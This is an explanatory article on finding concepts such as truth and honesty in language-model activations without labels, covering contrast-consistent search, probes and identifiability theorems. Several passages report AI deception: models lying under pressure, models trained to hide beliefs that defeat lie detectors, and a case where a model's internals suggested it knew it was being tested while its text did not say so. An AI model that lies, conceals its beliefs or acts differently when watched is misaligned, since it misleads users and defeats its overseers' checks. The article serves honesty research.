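# Can a model's latent concepts, such as honesty, be found without labels?

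## What it means to find a concept in a model without labels

Unsupervised concept discovery is the attempt to find whatever corresponds to a human concept, such as truth, politeness or honesty, inside a trained AI model. It does this without examples that a person has labeled, for instance as true or false. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text. Much of the practical interest is in whether a model's answers match what it internally represents as true.

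Asking the model is the obvious check, but training gives only weak reasons to trust its answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may copy their misconceptions, while one trained to earn high ratings may learn errors its raters cannot spot. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a recent example of a model's internals differing from its text. It describes a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into English sentences. When Anthropic tested whether its model Claude would take destructive actions while coding, these sentences suggested in 16% of cases that Claude thought it was being tested, though its own text never mentioned this. In ordinary use the rate was under 1%. Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong and sometimes contain details that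 appear nowhere in the original text.

Machine learning researchers usually train a detector on labeled data, such as statements that people know to be true or false. But people lack labels for the riskiest cases, which is the reason a DeepMind researcher gave for using unsupervised methods in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Labels for belief are even harder to get. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) observe in *Did you lie?* that showing a model is lying requires showing what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They tested four lie detectors, three of which read a model's internals or its output probabilities. Those three reached a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that the researchers had only prompted to lie, where 0.5 is guessing, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to hide a belief.

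### Truthfulness, honesty and latent knowledge

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. It defines an answer *y* to a question about some variable *Y* as truthful if *Y* has the value *y*, and as honest if *y* is the most probable value under the system's own model of the world, given what the system has observed.

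Honesty and accuracy can each occur without the other. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, uses the example of the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model whose training left it with the figure 9% would give that figure in reply to a plain question, which is honest but wrong. If a user then asked for a press release that makes poverty look worse, and the model wrote 11.4% to persuade readers while believing the number false, the release would be correct but the model would be dishonest. The paper adopts a definition of lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that someone accept it, so a statement can be a lie whether or not it is true.

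*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes false answers caused by capability failures, where the model faithfully expresses a mistaken belief, from those caused by dishonesty. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

"Belief" is a working term here. Ren and colleagues use it to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

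Latent knowledge is what a model represents about the world, whether or not it appears in the model's outputs. Friedl and colleagues take "latent" to mean hidden from the person asking. Their example is a drone that streams its laser-scanner data to a human operator. Both have the same data, but the operator can't interpret the raw points, while the drone's model may have a good estimate of what objects are around it and how far away they are.

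One of their theorems shows that, under suitable conditions, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed system are exactly the truthful ones. So a benchmark of questions the model can answer is a poor test of whether a detector has found truth or belief, because the two agree on nearly every item.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In current models each list is usually thousands of numbers long. Researchers often use the last token's activations at one layer to represent the whole text. The choice of layer can affect the results. Burns and colleagues got better results from the middle of the network than from its end for two of their six models.

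Suppose the list had only two numbers, and take four sentences that vary in truth and in politeness.

| Sentence | Activation | Sum of the two numbers | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, polite | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| true, rude | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| false, polite | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| false, rude | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The sum of the two numbers tracks truth, but neither number does by itself, since the first is 0 both for a true sentence and for a false one. Taking the sum amounts to measuring how far each point lies along the direction (1, 1). A direction here is a vector in activation space along which a concept varies. Politeness varies along a different direction, (1, −1).

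A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. A linear probe computes *p* = σ(θ·φ + *b*), where φ is the activation, θ is a direction, *b* is an offset, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With θ = (1, 1) and *b* = 0, the probe gives each true sentence a probability of 0.88 and each false one 0.12. A computer can find this θ immediately from the labels in the left-hand column.

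Without the column of labels, the data are just four points at the corners of a square. A quarter turn leaves the square looking the same but moves the truth direction onto the politeness direction, so the points give no reason to pick one direction over the other. Adding more sentences doesn't help if they are spread evenly over the same four corners.

### When the data settle the answer

The square lacks what is technically called identifiability. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) call a method identifiable if one can prove that, with enough data, it will find the factors that produced the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

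*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact definition of identifiability. An explanation of the data consists of a guess about how often each concept value occurs and a rule for how concept values produce activations. The researcher chooses which explanations to consider and which differences between them to ignore. An explanation is identifiable if every other explanation under consideration that predicts the same distribution of activations differs from it only in the ignored ways.

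Identifiability thus depends on the data, the assumptions and the thing sought. We can't say whether honesty is identifiable until we specify which explanations are allowed and what counts as the same answer. The definition also assumes unlimited data, so that the whole distribution of activations is known. A failure of identifiability is therefore not caused by having too few examples.

Squires and Ravikumar give a simple example of such a failure. Half of all observations are of type *u* and half are of type *v*. One possible explanation is that two concept values, *c* and *d*, are equally common, with *c* always producing *u* and *d* always producing *v*. Another is that a value *a* is three times as common as a value *b*, *a* produces *u* two-thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, and *b* always produces *v*. Both explanations predict this even split. But when a *v* is observed, the concept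 value is certainly *d* under the first explanation, while *a* and *b* are equally likely under the second.

Labels do not always solve this problem either. If all the true sentences in a dataset are polite and all the false ones are rude, only the points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) remain, and a probe trained on truth labels could equally be detecting politeness. *From Isolation to Entanglement (2025)* makes the general point that, without assumptions, no supervised or unsupervised method can separate two concepts that are perfectly correlated in the data, but that in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them.

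### Isolating, orienting and naming

Finding a concept involves three tasks that researchers often treat as one. Isolating a feature means finding a direction along which one concept varies and the others do not. Orienting it means deciding which end of that direction is "true" and which is "false". Naming it means establishing that the feature is, for example, honesty rather than politeness or popular opinion.

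In the square, someone who works out that the two concepts lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1) has isolated both, but still does not know which one is truth, or whether truth increases toward (1, 1) or toward (−1, −1).

The definition of identifiability leaves exactly these gaps because it treats reordering and rescaling the concepts as harmless. Since the order can change, the concepts remain unnamed. Rescaling, as both Joshi and colleagues and Squires and Ravikumar define it, includes multiplying by a negative number, which swaps a concept's two ends. A proof of identifiability in this sense therefore shows only that the concepts can be isolated. That is enough for many scientific purposes, but not for a lie detector, which would classify lies as honest if its sign were reversed.

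Orienting a direction, or deciding which end stands for the concept, is the easier of the remaining tasks because it takes a single yes-or-no decision. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives the two opposite answers to a question opposite scores. Reversing the direction preserves this property, so the search can't determine which end means "true". For their reported results, they used whichever orientation better matched the correct answers. They also sketched a way to choose without those answers. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence. The side where the probe puts that sentence is the false side. This method requires a model that represents the truth of compound sentences, and it assumes that the feature is truth.

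Most of the difficulty is in naming the concept that a method has found. In an experiment from the DeepMind talk, the researchers added to each film review the opinion of a character called Alice, which was unrelated to the review's real sentiment. The unsupervised method picked up Alice's opinion far more clearly than the sentiment.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) had models from four families answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the readings of truth probes also moved toward "true". Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the role's effect on the answers by at most 13%. A feature that changes with the role is hard to call "what is true". It might represent what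 the model believes while playing the role or what the character would believe, and the probe's accuracy on ordinary statements doesn't show which.

### How much supervision "without labels" allows

Researchers supply very different amounts of information to methods they call unsupervised. The methods that use the least need only activations from ordinary text. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features have no names, so a person has to look at examples and guess what each one represents.

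*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Anthropic's tool as unsupervised. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description, without anyone labeling the activations. But both copies start with everything the original model learned about English, so the features come out already named, though the names may be wrong.

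Pairs of texts carry more information than single texts. Joshi and colleagues pair texts that differ in several concepts but not in all, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", without labelling which concepts changed. A contrast pair is stricter, because it completes the same question with each of two opposite answers, so whoever builds it knows that exactly one version is true. In the square, a contrast pair holds politeness fixed, so the difference between its two activations is (2, 2) or (−2, −2). This removes the quarter-turn ambiguity but leaves the sign undetermined. Burns and colleagues also balanced the labels in each of their datasets, so the correct answers influenced even the unlabelled training data.

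A method that uses no labels can still name the concept in its task description. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe their method as working "without any supervision". It searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. However, the prompt asks whether a claim is true or false, and a hand-written rule states that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. A test they designed to fail shows how much the description contributes. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, told the model only to judge which of two poems was better, and got results no better than guessing. The words of a task description can point to a concept that the model already connects with them, but the model had no reason to connect "better" with mentioning the sun.

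Unsupervised methods often still use correct answers during evaluation. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) oriented their unsupervised probes by choosing the sign with the higher AUROC, the chance that a random true example outscores a random false one. They chose the layer by performance on a set of school mathematics problems. Neither choice trains the probe, and the sign adds only one bit of information, but both choices need correct answers, so nobody could make them this way on questions that no human can answer.

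Methods at the top of the scale use actual labels, but only a few or ones that are easy to get. In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train on labelled easy cases and hope the result holds on hard ones. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions to math problems.

The main views disagree about how far up this scale a method has to go. The most sceptical view, supported by impossibility theorems, is that unlabelled data never single out a concept and that every method that works depends on a label or an assumption. A second view is that truth has logical properties few other features share, and that a search can recognise it by them. A third is that pretraining has already picked out the concepts people care about, so a method only has to extract them. A fourth is that the geometry of activations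 may be enough to isolate concepts if they lie along straight directions and only a few are active at once. The last view accepts that raw data are not enough, but holds that very weak supervision, such as unlabelled pairs or a handful of labels, is sufficient.

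## The view that labels or assumptions are always needed

The argument that labels or assumptions are always needed grew out of the older statistical problem of separating signals when every recording mixes them. The standard method is independent component analysis (ICA). Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate it with four mixed signals that look like noise, from which ICA recovers the four originals without using any examples of them.

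In its basic form, ICA assumes that the observations *x* are weighted sums of hidden sources *s* that vary independently of one another. This is written *x* = *As*, where *A* is the matrix of unknown weights. The task is to find *A* from the observations alone.

This fails if the sources are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its averages and its covariances, which measure how pairs of signals vary together. With *n* signals there are about *n*²/2 covariances but *n*² unknown weights, so there are too few equations to find the weights. Non-Gaussian sources provide information beyond covariances. A sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the sources can be recovered by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the signals. The answer is unique apart from order, scale and sign,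 even if one of the sources is Gaussian.

People who hold this view still think unlabeled data can be useful. ICA, for example, needs no labels, but it relies on assumptions, the most fragile of which is that the mixing is linear.

### Nonlinear mixtures

If instead *x* = *f*(*s*), where *f* can be any smooth function that has an inverse, independence no longer identifies the sources. A construction that the mathematician Georges Darmois gave in 1952 shows why. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together also contain all the information in the original data.

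Starting from weight instead gives a different independent pair, weight and the height percentile among people of that weight. One could also start from body mass index, or almost any other quantity computed from height and weight, so independence gives no reason to prefer one of these pairs.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalized this result in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showing that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the possible mixing functions are restricted. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that Darmois's construction produces independent components even when the true sources are not independent, so independent outputs are not evidence that a method has found the sources.

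The 1999 paper also contains a less-cited positive result. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recounts that if there are only two sources and the mixing function preserves angles, the solution is unique up to a rotation. Time series add many constraints, because independent sources must stay independent at every time lag. Hyvärinen and colleagues review several proofs that nonlinear unmixing becomes possible under conditions of this kind.

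### The theorem of 2019

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to deep learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. At the time, researchers were training networks on unlabeled images, hoping to learn disentangled representations, in which each coordinate varies with one underlying factor, such as an object's shape or position.

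Their Theorem 1 concerns *d* > 1 continuous factors *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d) that are independent, so that their joint density is the product *p*(*z*₁)⋯*p*(*z*_d). For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, from the range of *z* onto itself, with two properties:

- ∂*f*ᵢ(*u*)/∂*u*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, at almost every point *u*. Changing any one of the old factors changes every one of the new ones, so the two sets are completely entangled.
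- *P*(*z* ≤ *u*) = *P*(*f*(*z*) ≤ *u*) for every *u*. The new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

Suppose that images come from factors *z* through some rule. A rival explanation is that they come from factors *f*(*z*) through a rule that first undoes *f* and then applies the original rule. Under both explanations, the same images occur equally often, so no number of images can favor one over the other. But a representation that is disentangled with respect to *z* is entangled with respect to *f*(*z*).

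The proof builds *f* in three steps. It first maps each factor separately onto a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles. It then applies a rotation that mixes every coordinate into every other, and finally maps each coordinate back to its original scale. Only the rotation entangles the factors, and it leaves the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians unchanged.

With two factors that are already standard Gaussians, only the rotation remains. Let *z*₁ be the size of a disc in an image and *z*₂ its brightness, and rotate by 45 degrees:

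*y*₁ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, *y*₂ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. So (*y*₁, *y*₂) has the same distribution as (*z*₁, *z*₂). But raising *y*₂ by 1 while holding *y*₁ fixed raises both size and brightness by 0.71. We would say that *y*₂ mixes size and brightness. Someone who began with the *y* factors could say that size mixes *y*₁ and *y*₂, since *z*₁ = (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/√2, and we couldn't use the images to decide who is right.

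Linear ICA can recover non-Gaussian factors, but non-Gaussianity doesn't help when the mixing can be nonlinear. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first moves from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.5. On the Gaussian scale, this is a move from (0, 0) to (1.28, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees makes it a move from (0, 0) to (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to the original scale gives new factors that move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82). Changing one original factor changes both new ones, even though the new factors are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

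### Truth and agreement as two bits

The theorem covers only continuous factors, and truth is usually yes-or-no, but the same symmetry can arise with bits. Let *T* be 1 if a statement is true and *A* be 1 if a person, Alice, agrees with it. Suppose for now that *T* and *A* are independent fair coin flips. The bit *T* XOR *A* is 1 when the two differ, meaning that Alice is mistaken.

If *T* is whether a statement is true, *A* is whether Alice thinks it is true, and all four values of (*T*, *A*) are equally likely, then all four values of (*T* XOR *A*, *A*) are equally likely too. Someone who sees only how often each pair of bits occurs therefore can't tell whether the first bit means "the statement is true" or "Alice is wrong about it". If 70% of the statements were true instead, the two pairs would occur with different frequencies, which could help tell the two meanings apart.

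| Values of the two bits | (*T*, *A*) or (*T* XOR *A*, *A*), half the statements true | (*T*, *A*), 70% true | (*T* XOR *A*, *A*), 70% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two right-hand columns differ. The bits in the last column are no longer independent, so anyone who assumes independent factors can rule it out as a description of those factors. Yeredor (2010) proved the general rule in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*. When independent bits are mixed through XOR, the distribution of the mixtures determines how the bits were combined, apart from their order, if and only if none of the original bits is a fair coin.

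The recovery is only partial, because Alice's bit is still split evenly in the table. Truth can be identified because it is the only bit among *T*, *A* and *T* XOR *A* that isn't split evenly, but Alice's agreement can't be distinguished from her being mistaken. If truth were split evenly and Alice agreed with, say, 70% of statements, her agreement could be identified but truth could not. Benchmark builders often make half the statements true, as Burns and colleagues did, and in this toy model that balance makes truth unrecoverable.

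When neither bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a method can isolate both but can't determine which concept each one represents. Extra information could identify the truth bit, for example that 70% of the statements are true and Alice agrees with 60%.

An assumption also has to be correct to be useful. Real people's opinions depend at least somewhat on what is true. Suppose half the statements are true, and Alice is right about 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Then *T* and *A* are not independent, but whether Alice is mistaken is independent of each of them separately. A method that looks for independent bits would reject the pair (*T*, *A*). It would instead report Alice's mistakes paired with either truth or Alice's opinion, and it couldn't tell which of those two pairs to choose. A wrong assumption thus brings back the confusion between what is true and what somebody believes,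 which is the confusion that matters most for a lie detector.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the day, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here ten) and rebuilds the image from them. Each variant adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each one with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven image datasets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The true factors behind the images were known, so they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

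The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

It is hard to get around this by training many models and keeping the best, because all six measures of disentanglement need the true factors. Quantities available without labels, such as how well the model rebuilds its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one dataset, with labels, and using them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random pick in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same and only the seed changed. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello,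 Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that they found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision. A longer study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), used over 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven measures and reached the same conclusions.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks were small, they were trained from scratch on mostly synthetic images, and none of them was a language model. The selection problem is more relevant today. Canavan and colleagues faced a mild form of it when they chose their probes' layer and sign.

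### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 rules out a method that works for every possible process behind the data. As Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a method that works on a particular dataset, or on all the datasets anyone cares about. Real processes may have structure that a method can exploit. Doing so requires two kinds of inductive bias. The method must prefer some solutions to others, and those preferred solutions must be the right ones for the data. The theorem covers only independent factors. The researchers expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it.

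*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes one such assumption, that a small change in one factor always moves the data at right angles to the movement caused by any other factor. If the factors are also independent, this makes them identifiable without labels. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although the paper presents it as a direct challenge, because the theorem allows any mixing process and the right-angle condition excludes most of them. The condition may well explain some successes, since the paper argues that variational autoencoders tend to favor solutions that satisfy it and that synthetic datasets often do too. It is unclear whether sentences about honesty satisfy it.

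Another gap is that the theorem is about factors behind data, whereas a lie detector needs a feature inside an already trained network. *From Isolation to Entanglement* draws this distinction between disentanglement research, which mostly studies how to learn a representation from scratch, and interpretability research, which tries to make sense of an existing one. With an existing network, researchers can not only collect activations but also look at outputs, or alter an activation and see what changes.

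### From images to language models

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the impossibility results to language models all the same. Their argument, together with the formal setup in Joshi and colleagues' paper on sparse shift autoencoders, comes down to four premises:

1. Concepts *c*, such as truth and politeness, give rise to text through an unknown process: *x* = *g*(*c*).
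2. The model turns text into activations, *z* = *f*(*x*), so the activations are a mixture of the concepts: *z* = *f*(*g*(*c*)).
3. An unsupervised method sees only the activations, and its training objective is equally satisfied by the concepts and by an invertible remix of them.
4. Nothing known about the mixture *f*(*g*(*c*)) excludes the remixes. (This is the disputed premise.)

If all four hold, no such method can be relied on to find truth, however much text it processes.

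The idea that concepts generate text is an idealization, as the position paper partly concedes. Nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare with, so the paper proposes asking instead which differences a given set of interactions can reveal. Its example is two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. On this view, interventions on a model can provide more information, but they also have limits. For instance, adding a direction to the activations may make a model more honest, but that direction may combine several concepts.

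For a plain autoencoder, the premise about training objectives follows from simple algebra. If any invertible function is added after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder, the two cancel out, so the reconstruction is unchanged even though the coordinates in the middle can be completely different. Sparse autoencoders allow less of this freedom because they also penalize having many active features, but according to the position paper, several sparse solutions can score about equally well. A convincing description of a feature doesn't prove much either, since automatic scores for such descriptions can be high even for random structure.

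Most of the disagreement is over whether the mixture could take any form, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could. Joshi and colleagues themselves assume that activations depend linearly on concepts, *z* = *Ac*, and cite a long line of evidence for this. A linear mixture is much easier to separate, as ICA shows, but the problem is not yet solved. In their analysis, reconstruction alone recovers changes in the concepts only up to an unknown linear remix, and they need unlabeled pairs and a sparsity condition to undo it. They also expect a model to have far more concepts than activation coordinates, in which case *A* has no inverse and basic ICA does not apply.

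Training itself also seems to restrict activations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that perfectly trained GPT-type models, given unlimited data, would all have the same activations just before the output, up to a linear transformation. For earlier layers, it proves that the activations are nearly the same up to rigid movements such as rotations, provided the rest of the network doesn't stretch or shrink distances too much. But a rotation alone can entangle size with brightness, and the result only compares one trained network with another; it doesn't show which directions in either network are concepts.

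An experiment in *From Isolation to Entanglement* gives some support to both sides. The researchers generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small language models. Probes trained on labels matched the known concepts substantially better than sparse autoencoders did, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated. The researchers advise using labels whenever the target concept is known in advance. Yet most of the autoencoder features responded to only one of the four concepts, whereas one would expect each feature to respond to all four if the mixture were as bad as the theorem allows. The usual fault was that a concept was spread over several features, typically about ten.

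Nanda and colleagues, whose position Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss, would judge a method by how well it does on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not anyone can prove that it finds a unique concept. The reply is that success on a test task counts for little if a different feature would have passed the same test and then failed in use. With a proof of identifiability, people at least know which assumption to check. This seems right for lie detection, where the important cases are the ones nobody can score. It supports labels less than it may appear to, however, because Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list probes among the methods that break down when the data change, and many probes learn from labels. Labels on easy statements don't determine what a probe will measure on hard ones, so a supervised detector also depends on an unproved assumption.

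## The view that truth can be recognised by its logic

ICA relies on assumptions about the hidden sources and how they mix, whereas Burns and colleagues rely on an assumption about the concept they want to find. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and if the question is clear-cut, one of them must be true. Few other features of a text behave this way. If a sentence is polite or about geography, its negation usually is too. So if a direction in a model's activations reliably gives opposite readings for a statement and its negation, it probably represents truth.

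The argument also requires the model to represent truth. Burns and colleagues expect it to, because truth is useful for many of the tasks that models learn. They also need the model to have a direction that separates true from false texts well enough for a probe trained on labels to find it, so the model must be able to classify a statement as true or false and must do so while processing the text. They concede that it isn't clear when these conditions hold.

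If the argument works, it applies even where people can't check the answers. Burns and colleagues imagine AI agents that learn to play *Diplomacy*, a game in which players gain by lying to each other. The agents' messages would be unreliable, but their activations might still represent whether the agents were lying. The researchers knew of no way to test such a case at the time. They treated the problem as an empirical question about existing models and did not look for a worst-case guarantee, so the impossibility theorems don't contradict them.

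### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from contrast pairs, here yes-or-no questions each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers run both versions through the model and record the activations, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻).

The two versions differ in their last word as well as in truth, so a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give perfectly opposite readings. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" versions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one.

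| Text | Activation | Mean of its half | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |

The subtraction leaves only truth because "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. If "Yes" were always right, all the "Yes" versions would be (5, 1) and so would their mean, so the subtraction would remove truth along with the word. For a similar reason, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* objects that the method may not be truly unsupervised, since all the original experiments used balanced training data.

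A linear probe then turns each centered activation into a probability, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. The search looks for the probe with the lowest average value of this loss over all pairs:

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Here is the loss for four possible probes on a single pair:

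| Probe | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes to both | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| No to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.65 |

The undecided probe is perfectly consistent, so the consistency term can't rule it out. The confidence term isn't enough by itself, because a probe that rejects both answers does as well on it as the good probe. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row leaves the loss at 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high value means true or false. Nothing in the loss refers specifically to truth, and DeepMind researchers later proved that other features can satisfy it.

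Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the probe's two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, ½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)]. If *p*⁺ is 0.8 and *p*⁻ is 0.1, the average is 0.85 and the answer is yes. If a probe gives 0.9 to both versions, the average is 0.5, which favours neither yes nor no.

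### Results on the models of 2022

The original experiments covered six models and ten datasets. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of reviews and the topic of a text, decide whether one text supports another, choose the ending that fits a story, and judge answers to factual and common-sense questions. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They used about nine prompts per dataset.

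"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model a question without giving examples and takes the answer the model rates as more probable. Models often assign a higher probability to one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This raised the average accuracy of prompting from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained a probe with correct labels to estimate the best accuracy CCS could reach.

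| Model | Prompting, calibrated | CCS | Principal component | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.3% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat prompting by 4 points on average, but without T5 the gain would be under 2 points. CCS also scored 12.5 points below the labeled probe. Still, people were surprised that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could do this well.

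The accuracy of CCS varied less with the wording of the prompt than that of calibrated prompting, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts compared with 6.1. A CCS probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, about the same as probes trained on those tasks. This makes it unlikely that CCS was only learning quirks of each dataset.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy under prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is only weak evidence that the model still represented the truth while its answers got worse. The misleading text had little effect on the other models, and the researchers found that correct answers in the same position had a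 similar effect, so the text may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy simply by being unusual. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA they tested. CCS's accuracy rose in the encoder, which processes the input, but in the decoder, which writes the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as accuracy under prompting did.

These models are now far behind the state of the art, but researchers still use the method on newer ones. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, with 30 random starts for each of nine datasets. When they read the activations at the answer word, accuracy was 99% to 100% on simple factual statements and translations, but only 59% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. On another dataset, accuracy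 averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between starts. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarize their study of unsupervised probes in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They report good results on Llama 3.1 in idealized conditions, but found no method that was reliable in more realistic ones.

### How much the pairs do by themselves

Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that doesn't require a specially designed loss function or a random starting point. For each question, they subtracted the centered activation of the "No" version from that of the "Yes" version. They then computed the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Questions whose differences fall on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the other.

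The principal component reached 69.2% accuracy, or 97% of the accuracy of CCS. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, reached 69.8%, or 98%. These comparisons with CCS slightly overstate how well the two methods do, because guessing already gives 50%. Above that baseline, they achieve 91% and 93% of what CCS does. The principal component also did much worse than CCS on T0, with 58.9% against 77.6%. Still, most of the success evidently comes from building the contrast pairs, and the special loss adds little.

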